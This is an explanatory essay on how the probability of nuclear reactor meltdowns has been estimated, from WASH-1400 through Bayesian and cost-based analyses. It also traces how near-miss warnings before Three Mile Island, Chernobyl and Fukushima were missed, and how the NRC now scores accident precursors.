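In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to direct the first full calculation of this kind. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's own experts, asked himself, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen's team of 60 people spent three years and about $4 million on the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400.

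The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one every 200 years among the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980. It estimated that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. The executive summary compared the risk from those 100 reactors with other dangers, and found that an accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor killing that many. The team admitted that it could not prove it had included every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that it had missed an important one.

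Critics attacked the study so fiercely that in 1977 the NRC appointed seven outside experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group was certain that the estimate's margin of error was too narrow, but could not tell whether the estimate itself was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had too little data on many components, had dealt poorly with failures with a shared cause, and had used some statistical methods that were wrong. The reviewers were also not convinced by the team's dismissal of fires and earthquakes as minor contributors. But the team had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, which biased the estimate upward. In a television interview (*Nuclear Reactors*, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report), Lewis said he thought Rasmussen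 agreed about the uncertainty.

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless considered the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more, mainly to find out which accidents mattered most. It had already identified a valve problem as the largest contributor to the risk of a meltdown in pressurised water reactors, and engineers had dealt with the problem where it applied. It had also shown that small leaks, human errors and the faults behind ordinary shutdowns contributed heavily to the risk, but the reviewers complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this. Six months later, a small leak and errors by a misled crew destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island.

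By then the NRC had announced that it did not regard the study's overall risk figures as reliable. But a contractor's report, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, argued that the study's estimate of a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per reactor-year was probably 12 times too high, although it also found the error margin 13 times too small. Three Mile Island makes the lower figure hard to believe, though a single accident cannot settle the question. American reactors of the types in the study had run for perhaps 500 reactor-years by March 1979. The chance of a meltdown in that time was 2.5% at the study's rate and 0.2% at a twelfth of that rate.

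Later estimates were lower. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) traces the American figures from an average of about 1 in 11,000 for five plants in 1990 to about 1 in 50,000 in a 2008 report by the Electric Power Research Institute. Estimates for new designs are much lower still. According to Raju, the French company Areva calculated a core damage frequency of about 1 in 1.4 million for its EPR reactor, Westinghouse about 1 in 2 million for its AP1000, and Indian officials 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam.

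### Counting accidents

The three famous accidents ruined five reactor cores, three of them at Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Suppose that accidents happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per reactor-year. The number of accidents in T reactor-years then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k accidents is

P(k) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

The rate that best fits the record is the number of accidents, k, divided by the reactor-years of operation, T. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years give a rate of one per about 6,700 reactor-years, and five give one per 4,000.

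Statisticians estimate how far off such an estimate could be by looking for the rates that would make the record surprising. If the true rate were 1 in 32,000, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be 2.5%. If it were 1 in 2,300, the chance of three or fewer would also be 2.5%. These two rates are the ends of the 95% interval.

| | Fukushima counted as one accident | Fukushima counted as three |
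|---|---|---|
| Accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | 3 | 5 |
| Best estimate | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 95% interval | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |

Based on three past accidents, the roughly 415 reactors now operating would have another about once every 16 years, but the uncertainty interval runs from once every 5 or 6 years to once every 78.

People sometimes mistake these expected numbers of accidents for probabilities. Two months after Fukushima, the engineer Bernard Laponche and the economist Benjamin Dessus counted four reactor explosions in 14,000 reactor-years and multiplied that rate by Europe's 143 reactors and 30 years. They got about 1.2 and declared an accident in the European Union a statistical certainty. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque objected that no probability can exceed 1. By the formula above, an expected 1.2 accidents means a 70% chance of at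 least one. For France alone, Laponche and Dessus's expected number was 0.49, which means a 39% chance.

The same formula can test the calculated figures for ordinary plants. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) puts these between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for existing water-cooled reactors. At 1 in 10,000, the world should have had about two accidents by now, with about a one-in-three chance of three or more. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more is roughly 1 in 900. The actual record therefore fits the higher figure quite well but would be very unlikely under the lower one.

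### What a record without accidents can show

Countries and manufacturers often point out that they have never had a meltdown. The longer such a record is, the stronger it is as evidence of safety. If the chance of an accident is p in each of n independent trials, the chance of having no accidents is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, but not how far below.

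Rasmussen's team thought it significant that American commercial reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the meltdown rate from that record is 1 in 67 per reactor-year, about 300 times the rate the team had calculated. In 2011 India's prime minister called the country's safety record over 335 reactor-years "impeccable". Raju calculated that even if Indian reactors melted down at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, twice the world average by his count, there would be about a two-in-three chance of no accident over a slightly longer record of 394 reactor-years.

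To support a claim of 1 in a million in this way, the industry would need 3 million reactor-years without a meltdown, which would take today's fleet more than 7,000 years. The world's reactors have run for roughly 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima without another meltdown. That rules out rates above about 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, which the earlier record had largely ruled out already. Other fields with rare disasters have the same difficulty. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) applies the rule to space settlements and finds that showing a 99% chance of surviving a century would take about 30,000 settlement-years without a catastrophe.

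### Combining calculation and experience

Bayesian statistics offers a way to use both kinds of evidence. An analyst begins with a prior, a statement of what she believed about the rate before looking at the accidents, and updates it with the record. For rare events the arithmetic is easy if she expresses the prior as imaginary experience, *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years. After *k* real accidents in T reactor-years, the new estimate is

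(a + k) / (b + T)

The ratio a/b is her best guess, and for a given ratio, a larger b means she is more confident in it. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque turned the American calculation from 1990 into a prior of 1 accident in 10,000 reactor-years. The table applies that prior and three others to the three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years.

| Belief before seeing the record | Imaginary experience | Estimate afterwards |
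|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | None, but one extra accident | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 accident in 10,000 reactor-years | 1 in 7,500 |
| 1 in a million, held loosely | 0.01 accidents in 10,000 reactor-years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million, held firmly | 1 accident in a million reactor-years | 1 in 255,000 |

Two analysts who both start from 1 in a million can reach estimates that differ by a factor of 25 because they trust the calculation to different degrees. The Lewis review found the margins of error in this type of calculation far too narrow, so it is hard to justify giving the calculation as much weight as a million reactor-years of experience. With any moderate degree of trust, three accidents are enough to raise the estimate to roughly 1 in 10,000.

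### Testing the manufacturers' claims

Raju used Bayesian methods to estimate the probability that the manufacturers' figures were right. He counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. His list includes one core at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, as well as two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, and one at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. Extending his count to 20,000 reactor-years, with no new accidents, lowers the rate to one per 2,500.

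He assumed a constant rate and started with a prior that treated all rates as equally likely. The probability that the true rate was as low as Areva's figure for the EPR was then 5 in a trillion trillion. Counting Fukushima as a single accident raised this to 3 in a billion billion. He also tried a model in which reactors became steadily safer with experience, and the probability was still no higher than about 1 in 100 billion.

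Most of those numbers are weak evidence against Areva's claim, because the claim was about a new design and Raju tested it against old reactors. Only his model of improving safety addresses this objection, and it limits the total improvement since the first commercial reactors to a factor of 50. Areva's figure for the EPR is more than 700 times lower than the observed rate, so his assumptions nearly ruled it out before he looked at any accidents. He did show that the historical fleet was far less safe than manufacturers say their new reactors are, and that their claims require an enormous improvement in safety.

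He has better arguments for doubting that improvement. Boeing calculated that the batteries of its new 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in the first 52,000. Reactor suppliers have also refused to accept liability for accidents in India, even though insuring a reactor up to the legal limit would cost only about 2,500 rupees a year if the Kudankulam figure of 1 in 10 million were right. Their refusal suggests that they don't believe the figure, though they may have other reasons, including the fear that a future government would ignore the limit.

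### How much Fukushima changed the estimate

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque asked how much one more accident should change the estimated chance of a meltdown. They compared four statistical models using a list of ten core melts from 1959 to 2011. The list counts Fukushima as one accident and includes melts at three experimental or prototype reactors.

| Model | Before Fukushima | After Fukushima | Change |
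|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,620 | 1 in 1,500 | up 8% |
| Constant rate, with a prior from the 1990 calculation | 1 in 2,460 | 1 in 2,280 | up 8% |
| Rate falling steadily over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | about 3 times |
| Recent years count for more | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 510 | 44 times |

They preferred the last model because a statistical test rejected the assumption that every year's evidence deserves equal weight. The model discounts old evidence by about 19% a year, so an accident ten years ago counts an eighth as much as one today. The paper's summary reports a tenfold rise in risk, which newspapers and later authors could easily take as the result, but its table gives a 44-fold rise. Applying the discount by hand to the dates of the ten accidents also gives a rise of about fortyfold.

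Neither number is a good measure of how dangerous reactors had become. No reactor on the list had melted between 1989 and 2011, so earlier meltdowns carried almost no weight in the model by then, and a single accident dominated the estimate. A rate of 1 in 510 would have meant nearly one meltdown a year across the world's 433 reactors, and none followed. The constant-rate models have the opposite flaw, because they give the primitive reactors of 1960 the same weight as modern ones. A two- or threefold rise is easier to defend, because Fukushima showed that a regulator in a rich democracy could overlook a hazard for decades.

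The published article, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2014), compares three definitions of an accident from 1952 to 2012. Its summary no longer gives the tenfold figure and states only that the preferred model produces a larger increase than the others. The assumption of independence failed when less serious accidents were included, so the case for the preferred model depends on which events are counted.

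### Counting smaller accidents by their cost

Because there have been so few meltdowns, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, counted many other kinds of nuclear accident as well. They searched published reports for accidents anywhere in the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to power plants, that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They found 174 between 1946 and 2014 and put a dollar cost on each, including $6 million for every death.

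Accidents costing more than $20 million became much rarer after the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl. By 2014 they happened at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. Their median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. The largest accidents did not become cheaper in the same way, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents.

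The authors described the costs since 1980 with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than x million dollars is

(x / 20)^(−0.55)

Under this formula, accidents ten times as expensive are only about three and a half times as rare. The formula has no finite average, because the rare, very expensive accidents contribute more than all the others. Calculating an average therefore requires assuming a largest possible accident. If that accident is Fukushima, the estimated worldwide cost of nuclear accidents is about $1.5 billion a year. If it is ten times as large, the estimate rises to about $5.5 billion. The estimate thus depends heavily on how much worse than Fukushima an accident could be.

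Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, one like Chernobyl within 27 and one like Fukushima within 50. Their warning of "tremendous estimation uncertainty" is justified, because they have plenty of data on how often moderately costly accidents happen but only a few disasters from which to estimate how often the most expensive ones do. In the records of radioactive releases, they also found four "dragon kings", extreme events that do not fit the pattern of the smaller ones. Three Mile Island is one of the four, although very little harmful material escaped there, because the scale they used measures the quantity of radioactivity without regard to how much harm it can do.

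An analysis by Sornette and colleagues of a smaller version of the database, with 99 events, found that the cost distribution had not changed over time. The larger study, with 174 events, found a clear change around 1980. Conclusions about change over time are therefore not very secure, since adding 75 events reversed the result. Both analyses found, however, that very expensive accidents are much more common than a simple extrapolation from routine faults would suggest. The smaller one estimated that accidents costing over $1 billion are about a hundred times as frequent as the risk calculations of the 1970s implied.

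### Do these accidents belong in one count?

All of these estimates depend on what their authors chose to count.

| What counts | Events per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Three famous accidents | 1 in 6,700 |
| Five famous reactor cores | 1 in 4,000 |
| Eight commercial core-damage accidents, to 2012 (Raju) | 1 in 1,900 |
| Ten core melts, including experimental reactors, to 2011 (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque) | 1 in 1,500 |
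| Any accident costing over $20 million, in 2014 (Wheatley and colleagues) | 1 in 330 to 1 in 500 |

A broad definition of a meltdown gives statisticians more data, but makes their estimates less informative about disasters. The 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent in France, for example, melted only about 50 kilograms of fuel. An estimate of the chance of another Chernobyl should exclude it, but there is more reason to include it when checking a calculated core damage frequency. Including such accidents can change the result of that check. At the rate in WASH-1400, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is 8%, so three accidents would not be strong evidence that the rate is too low. The chance of six or more (Raju counts six, taking Fukushima as one) is 1 in 1,700.

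Defenders of nuclear power object more strongly to the mixing of old designs with new ones. They argue that engineers have repaired faults after each accident, so the next reactor to melt down will differ from all of those in the count. Wheatley and colleagues reply that drivers and companies also learn from their accidents, yet insurers still find regular patterns in the claims. This reply works for moderate accidents, which happen about once a year, but it is weak for meltdowns, which are so few that adding or removing one changes the whole trend. Leaving out Chernobyl, whose design was the most unusual, lowers the estimated rate only slightly, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima remain, and water-cooled reactors of broadly those types account for most of the world's reactor-years.

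Raju argues that the three meltdowns at Fukushima must count as three accidents, since all three reactors contributed to the operating experience in the denominator. He is right about the average rate. But the Poisson formula assumes that accidents are independent, and one wave caused all three meltdowns. The five accidents in the record therefore amount to only three independent events, and the interval based on five is narrower than it should be. The calculations have a similar weakness. According to Sornette and colleagues, they usually cover one reactor at a time, assume that its surroundings remain in good order, and leave out earthquakes or floods that hit several reactors and the roads to them at once.

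Finally, the world average may not apply to a particular plant. If nine plants in ten have a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 and the tenth has one of 1 in 1,000, the fleet average is about 1 in 9,000. That is close to what the record shows, even though the calculated figure of 1 in 100,000 is correct for 90% of the plants. It is hard to tell which plants are the more dangerous ones. Bizet and Lévêque point out that the calculations assume that everyone follows the safety rules and that no unknown dangers exist, and a plant where these assumptions fail can look as good on paper as any other. Near misses are more frequent than accidents and can help identify such plants, which is one reason regulators score them too.

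Governments have to decide whether to build reactors before statisticians agree on the chance of an accident. Bizet and Lévêque suggest calculating the expected cost of accidents with both the most optimistic and the most pessimistic probabilities, then choosing a point between the two results based on how much the decision-maker dislikes uncertainty. For a new EPR in Britain, they assumed that a large release would cost €180 billion. Even with a pessimistic probability of 1 in 10,000 per year, accidents added only about €1.70 to the cost of a megawatt-hour, or €7 if wider economic damage was included, which is small compared with the cost of building the plant. Raju assumed similar damage from a smaller reactor and an accident rate of 1 in 3,000, and found that accidents would add roughly 10% to the price of Indian electricity.

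## Near misses: the warnings that were lost and the systems built to catch them

A meltdown usually takes several failures in a row, and the first few often happen at a plant without the last. Engineers call such an event a precursor, meaning a fault or incident that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. Part of what went wrong in each of the three accidents had happened before, and somebody had noticed it.

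### Before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Babcock & Wilcox had made the reactor, as well as the one at Three Mile Island. Cooling water escaped through the valve, but the water level in the pressurizer rose because steam from boiling elsewhere in the circuit pushed liquid into it. The operators thought the reactor had recovered and turned off the emergency injection. They had to restart the injection 20 to 30 minutes later, when the level collapsed. The reactor was nearly new and running at about a tenth of full power, so its fuel produced little decay heat and nothing melted.

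Bert Dunn, who managed Babcock & Wilcox's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote in a memo of 9 February 1978, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978), that it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the same event would have uncovered the core if the reactor had been at full power with fuel that had been in use for longer. He blamed his own company for giving operators too little information. He proposed that operators stop the emergency injection only if a second system had been supplying more water than the first for about ten minutes, or if the pressure was back to normal and the water was no hotter than usual. At Three Mile Island 13 months later, the pressure was far below normal when the crew cut back the injection, so Dunn's rule would have forbidden it.

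Dunn sent the memo to the company's licensing manager and copied it to ten colleagues. The department that wrote instructions for customers worried that continued injection would fill the pressurizer completely, and in August 1978 it asked another group of engineers to settle the question. Nobody had sent the new instructions to any plant by the time of the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which Kemeny chaired, concluded that the warning "fell between the cracks" and that heeding it could have prevented the accident.

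Babcock & Wilcox had other warnings. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had studied small leaks and asked what operators would do if the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell. The company received his report in April 1978, took nine months to reply and never told its other customers about it. By then, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants the company had supplied. It did not tell customers about those failures either, or use them in its training courses to show that a valve stuck open is a small leak.

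The NRC handled warnings no better. James Creswell, one of its inspectors, spent more than a year trying to interest his colleagues in the problems at Davis-Besse. He finally raised the problems with two of the agency's commissioners in March 1979, six days before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Staff at Three Mile Island had also seen the valve fail. It stuck open at Unit 2 a year before the accident, and the owner responded by installing an indicator lamp in the control room. The lamp misled the crew in 1979 because it showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. High temperatures in the pipe downstream of the valve should have revealed the leak, and the plant's procedures required operators to close the backup valve if that pipe went above 130°F. But the pipe had been hotter than that for weeks and nobody had closed the backup valve, so a high reading no longer alarmed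 anyone.

Even if the manufacturer had sent a letter, it might not have reached the operators in time. Kemeny's commission found that technical analysts without a nuclear background or instructions sorted the reports Three Mile Island received from other plants. Passing a summary to the right person sometimes took several months, and the reviewer in the training department often took several more to read it. Operators got one two-hour class a year on events at other plants.

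Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, worked out from television reports what must have happened at Three Mile Island. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he recalls his disbelief that the crew there had not known about his plant.

### Before Chernobyl and Fukushima

Secrecy kept the lessons of the first Soviet warning from reaching Chernobyl. In November 1975 operators at the Leningrad plant restarted a reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's with few control rods in the core. Power in one part of the core rose faster than they could control it, and a fuel channel burst. The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that built the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the energy ministry, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident.

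The other plants did receive the 1983 warning from Ignalina that inserting the control rods could briefly strengthen the reaction. But INSAG later found that many people had assumed the conditions that would make this dangerous could never arise, and the operators kept treating the emergency shutdown button as safe to press at any time.

Nuclear plants had warnings about flooding in the two decades before the Fukushima accident. In October 1991 seawater leaked from a corroded pipe into the turbine building of Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1 and disabled one of its emergency diesel generators. TEPCO treated the leak as a plumbing problem and left the generators in the basements. In December 1999 a storm drove water over the dykes around the Blayais plant, on the Gironde estuary in south-western France. The water flooded underground rooms and disabled safety pumps at two reactors, and blocked roads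 delayed staff coming to help. The owner, Électricité de France, raised the dykes, sealed openings and reassessed the flood risk at its other plants.

Partly because of the flood at Blayais, a study group from Japan's regulator and utilities examined flooding, and in 2006 it found that a wave one metre above ground level could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 5. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that an earthquake off the coast could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres onto the site. Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, and TEPCO's official estimate of the largest wave was under 6 metres.

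The calculation relied on a government panel's opinion that a great earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including stretches with no record of one. TEPCO's managers doubted this, and in July 2008 they decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question before they built anything. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

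Unlike Dunn's memo, this warning reached people with the authority to act on it, and they postponed a decision. A better system for passing on warnings would have helped at Three Mile Island and perhaps at Chernobyl, but TEPCO also needed someone who could insist on a decision.

### Who reads the reports now

Rogovin's inquiry into Three Mile Island recommended that the utilities and the NRC systematically study operating experience across the industry. The NRC created an office to do this and made Michelson its first director. The agency's commissioners later insisted that the work stay independent of the staff who license plants. Kemeny's commission had criticised those staff for setting general problems aside.

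In the United States, a plant's operators must now telephone the NRC within hours if a reactor shuts down unexpectedly or loses an important safety system. Within 60 days the owner must send a written licensee event report covering the causes, the equipment that failed and the repairs. The form of these reports dates from 1984. Owners must also report some conditions that caused no accident, such as a pump that failed a test and had probably been broken for weeks.

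Two groups then read the reports. NRC staff and contractors look for problems that may affect other plants. They can propose a new rule, ask plant owners for a formal response, or send an information notice, which tells owners about an event but cannot require them to act. Engineers at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979, read reports from plants in the United States and abroad and choose the ones with lessons for other operators. INPO circulates these to its members and adds recommendations to the most important. When its inspectors visit plants, they check whether staff have carried out the recommendations. Nobody did such checks before 1979, and they address the problem of the summaries that sat unread at Three Mile Island.

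Countries share reports of events at their plants through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, run jointly by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The system grew out of a Nuclear Energy Agency scheme from around 1980, which the IAEA soon extended to its own members, including the Soviet bloc. A coordinator in each country, usually at the regulator, picks events that others could learn from and reports their causes and lessons. Only regulators, operators and other approved users can read the full reports, which makes countries more willing to be frank but prevents outsiders from checking what they leave out.

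Reporting to the international system is voluntary in practice, and the system receives fewer than a hundred reports a year from about 400 reactors. American owners alone sent the NRC 165 event reports in 2024. The international system therefore includes only events that national authorities thought worth sharing. It would probably not have revealed the 1975 accident at Leningrad, because the Soviet authorities were hiding it from their own operators.

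### How the NRC scores a near miss

Once enough reports are coming in, the difficulty is deciding which ones matter. In 1978 the Lewis group, which reviewed the Reactor Safety Study, recommended analysing real events with the methods Rasmussen's team had used for hypothetical ones. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the following year. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) credits the programme with pioneering this field of safety work.

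The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Reviewers at the Idaho National Laboratory read every event report from a power reactor, except those about security. They keep reports that involve a complicated shutdown, a loss of power or coolant, or the failure of a safety system, along with any others they think could have led to core damage. This removes about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst examines the rest. The analyst rejects some quickly, for example because the faulty equipment would still have worked. For the others, the analyst takes a risk model of that plant, built from event trees and fault trees, and changes it to match what happened.

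If an event forced the reactor to shut down, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage, given what failed. The analyst models those failures as certain, unless the staff could have repaired the equipment in time, and gives everything else its ordinary chance of failing.

The invented plant in the event tree above illustrates this. It loses grid power once in 20 years and has a core damage frequency of 7 in a million per reactor-year. Once the grid has failed, the 1-in-20 frequency no longer applies, and the conditional core damage probability is 0.000007 ÷ 0.05, or about 1 in 7,000. If one of the two diesel generators also fails to start, the chance of losing all diesel power rises from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 50, and the conditional core damage probability rises to about 1 in 480.

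If a piece of equipment was broken but nothing tested it, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted:

increase in core damage probability = (risk per year with the fault − normal risk per year) × years the fault lasted

If one generator at the invented plant is broken for three months and the grid doesn't fail during that time, the increase is 0.05 × (0.0021 − 0.00014) × 0.25, or about 24 in a million. The increase is proportional to how long the fault lasts.

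The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million. Inspectors use a matching set of colours for faults they blame on the plant's owner, as the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains.

| Chance of core damage | The programme's term | Inspection colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress | Red |
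| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Important precursor | Red |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Precursor | Yellow |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Precursor | White |
| Below 1 in a million | Not a precursor | Green |

The threshold can be higher for events that shut a reactor down. The analyst calculates the score the plant would get if it permanently lost its main feedwater supply or its condenser, with all its safety equipment intact, and uses that score as the threshold if it is above 1 in a million. This keeps routine shutdowns out of the count, but one event can count while another with a similar score does not. In 2024, a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana scored 6 in a million and did not count because the plant's threshold was 18 in a million. A loss of grid power at South Texas the same year scored 4 in a million and did count.

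### A storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020 a derecho, a line of violent thunderstorms, crossed Iowa and hit the Duane Arnold plant, which had a single boiling water reactor. Christopher Hunter, an NRC risk analyst, reconstructed the event in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021). Grid disturbances started both emergency diesel generators at 12:35. At 12:49 the plant lost its grid supply and the reactor shut down. The wind, which may have peaked near 130 miles an hour, had damaged all six lines supplying the site with power. A steam-driven pump kept the core covered with water.

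River water cooled the diesel generators, and the storm had filled it with debris. About ten hours after the shutdown, the debris clogged a strainer and cut the flow to one generator from 1,100 to 800 gallons a minute. Operators opened a bypass within 15 minutes, and the generator kept running. Grid power returned to the safety equipment about 25 hours after the plant had lost it. The core was never damaged, and the NRC's inspectors found no violations of more than minor significance.

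Hunter began by setting the probability of losing grid power in a storm to 1 and the probability of every other initiating event to zero. He entered the clogged strainer as a failure, along with a fire pump that was out of service for maintenance. Because the grid lines were down for 23 hours, he also assumed that the staff could not have restored grid power within 12 hours. Both diesel generators had worked, so he left them with their usual chances of failing. The model then gave him every combination of further failures that would have damaged the core. The six most likely were:

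| What else would have had to go wrong | Chance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Both diesel generators and both steam-driven pumps fail | 2.3 in 10,000 | 35% |
| Both generators fail; the staff cool the core for a time but cannot vent the containment | 0.9 in 10,000 | 15% |
| Both generators fail, and so do the portable ones | 0.6 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Both generators fail, and the operators do not declare the long blackout that would prompt them to use the portable equipment | 0.5 in 10,000 | 8% |
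| A generator works, but the staff cannot remove heat from the containment or keep adding water later | 0.4 in 10,000 | 6% |
| A generator works, but both steam-driven pumps fail and the operators do not lower the pressure so that other pumps can take over | 0.3 in 10,000 | 5% |

The total was about 6 in 10,000. After allowing for uncertainty in the failure rates, Hunter reported an average of 8 in 10,000, with a 90% range from 1 to 20 in 10,000. Duane Arnold had only two safety-grade diesel generators and no neighbouring reactor to borrow power from, so losing grid power was more dangerous there than at many plants.

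American plants acquired the portable generators and pumps in the table after Fukushima, under a programme called FLEX. Without them the score would have been about ten times higher, at nearly 8 in 1,000, and the storm would have ranked as the worst American precursor since 1985. This difference is some of the clearest evidence that a lesson from one of the three accidents reduced the risk of a later one, although the staff at Duane Arnold never had to use the equipment.

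The result also depended on many judgements. The standard model for Duane Arnold did not include bypassing a clogged strainer, so Hunter added it and gave the operators a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to do it. There was little experience with the portable equipment, and he assumed it would fail three times as often as permanent equipment. If people were five times as likely to make mistakes with it as he assumed, the score would rise by 135%. If bypassing the strainer doubled the chance that the generator would break down, the score would rise by 89%. An analyst who made different but reasonable judgements could have reached a score two or three times as high, which would have put the storm in the "significant" category.

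NRC staff next modelled a similar storm at eight other plants to see whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. They found that the extra risk varied a good deal but was not high enough at any of them to justify immediate orders. In August 2021, a year after the storm, the NRC's *Information Notice 2021-03* (2021) described the event to every American plant. The generators powered the pumps that supplied river water, and the river water cooled the generators, so losing either would eventually mean losing both. The staff listed three features that would help most: a way to bypass the strainers, another source of cooling water for the generators, and extra generators that do not need river water.

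The notice gave plant managers something definite to check, which Babcock & Wilcox's customers had never received after Davis-Besse. But as an information notice, it imposed no requirements, so owners could decide whether to act.

### Ten precursors in 2024

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the programme's figures for 2024. Reviewers read 165 event reports from that year and passed 24 to the analysts. Eight of those described precursors, which counted as nine because a faulty generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania affected two reactors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor at Waterford, where a generator broke down during a test and the owner had not filed a report.

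Six of the ten events concerned diesel generators or their ventilation, and none of the scored events scored nearly as high as the storm at Duane Arnold. At the Catawba plant in South Carolina, a failed part in a ventilation system left a generator unreliable for 274 days. The NRC has counted 16 precursors involving generator failures in three years, matching the programme's three-year record, set in 1990–1992.

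From 2015 to 2024 the NRC counted 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two losses of grid power, including the one at Duane Arnold, account for about 65% of the total calculated risk. Similarly, the few most expensive accidents account for most of the industry's losses.

Hunter found no significant upward trend in any kind of precursor over the decade, and took this as a sign that the owners' safety programmes and the NRC's oversight were working. This is weak evidence, because with only about seven precursors a year, a statistical test is likely to detect only a steep trend. If the true rate had doubled steadily over the ten years, a standard test would have missed the change about half the time. The total risk is even harder to track, because it depends heavily on when two events happened.

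The count also depends on how thoroughly people look for precursors. Half of the precursors in the past decade came from inspection findings, not from separate analyses by the precursor programme. NRC staff have planned changes to the inspection programme in response to a 2025 presidential order to cut unnecessary burdens. If inspectors spend less time at plants, the count could fall without any improvement in safety.

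### Do the scores mean anything?

The NRC has also scored events from before the programme existed, back to 1969. Its list of significant precursors, those with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, has 57 entries, 36 of them from before the accident at Three Mile Island. Adding up the scores for those 36 provides a rough test, because if the scores are right, the total is the number of meltdowns the events should have produced on average.

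The precursor scores total about 0.95. If the events were independent, the chance that at least one would have ended in a meltdown was about two in three. None did, but within ten years of the first event, a similar one melted the core at Three Mile Island. The Reactor Safety Study's rate implied only about 0.025 meltdowns over the same period, so anyone who had added up the scores in early 1979 would have had good reason to distrust the official figure.

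Two events make up most of that total. In March 1975 an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks at Browns Ferry in Alabama set fire to electrical cables, which disabled all of Unit 1's emergency cooling systems. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at 4 in 10. In March 1978 a power failure in the instruments at Rancho Seco in California cut off the main feedwater, and false readings led the operators to think the steam generators still held enough water. The NRC's estimate for that event is 3 in 10. Estimates this high depend heavily on what analysts assume about the crew's ability to improvise, and the NRC acknowledges that the simple calculations it used until 1992 may have exaggerated some of them. It also thinks it has undercounted precursors from the 1970s and 1980s, because reviewers then usually ignored a failed safety system if a duplicate was still working.

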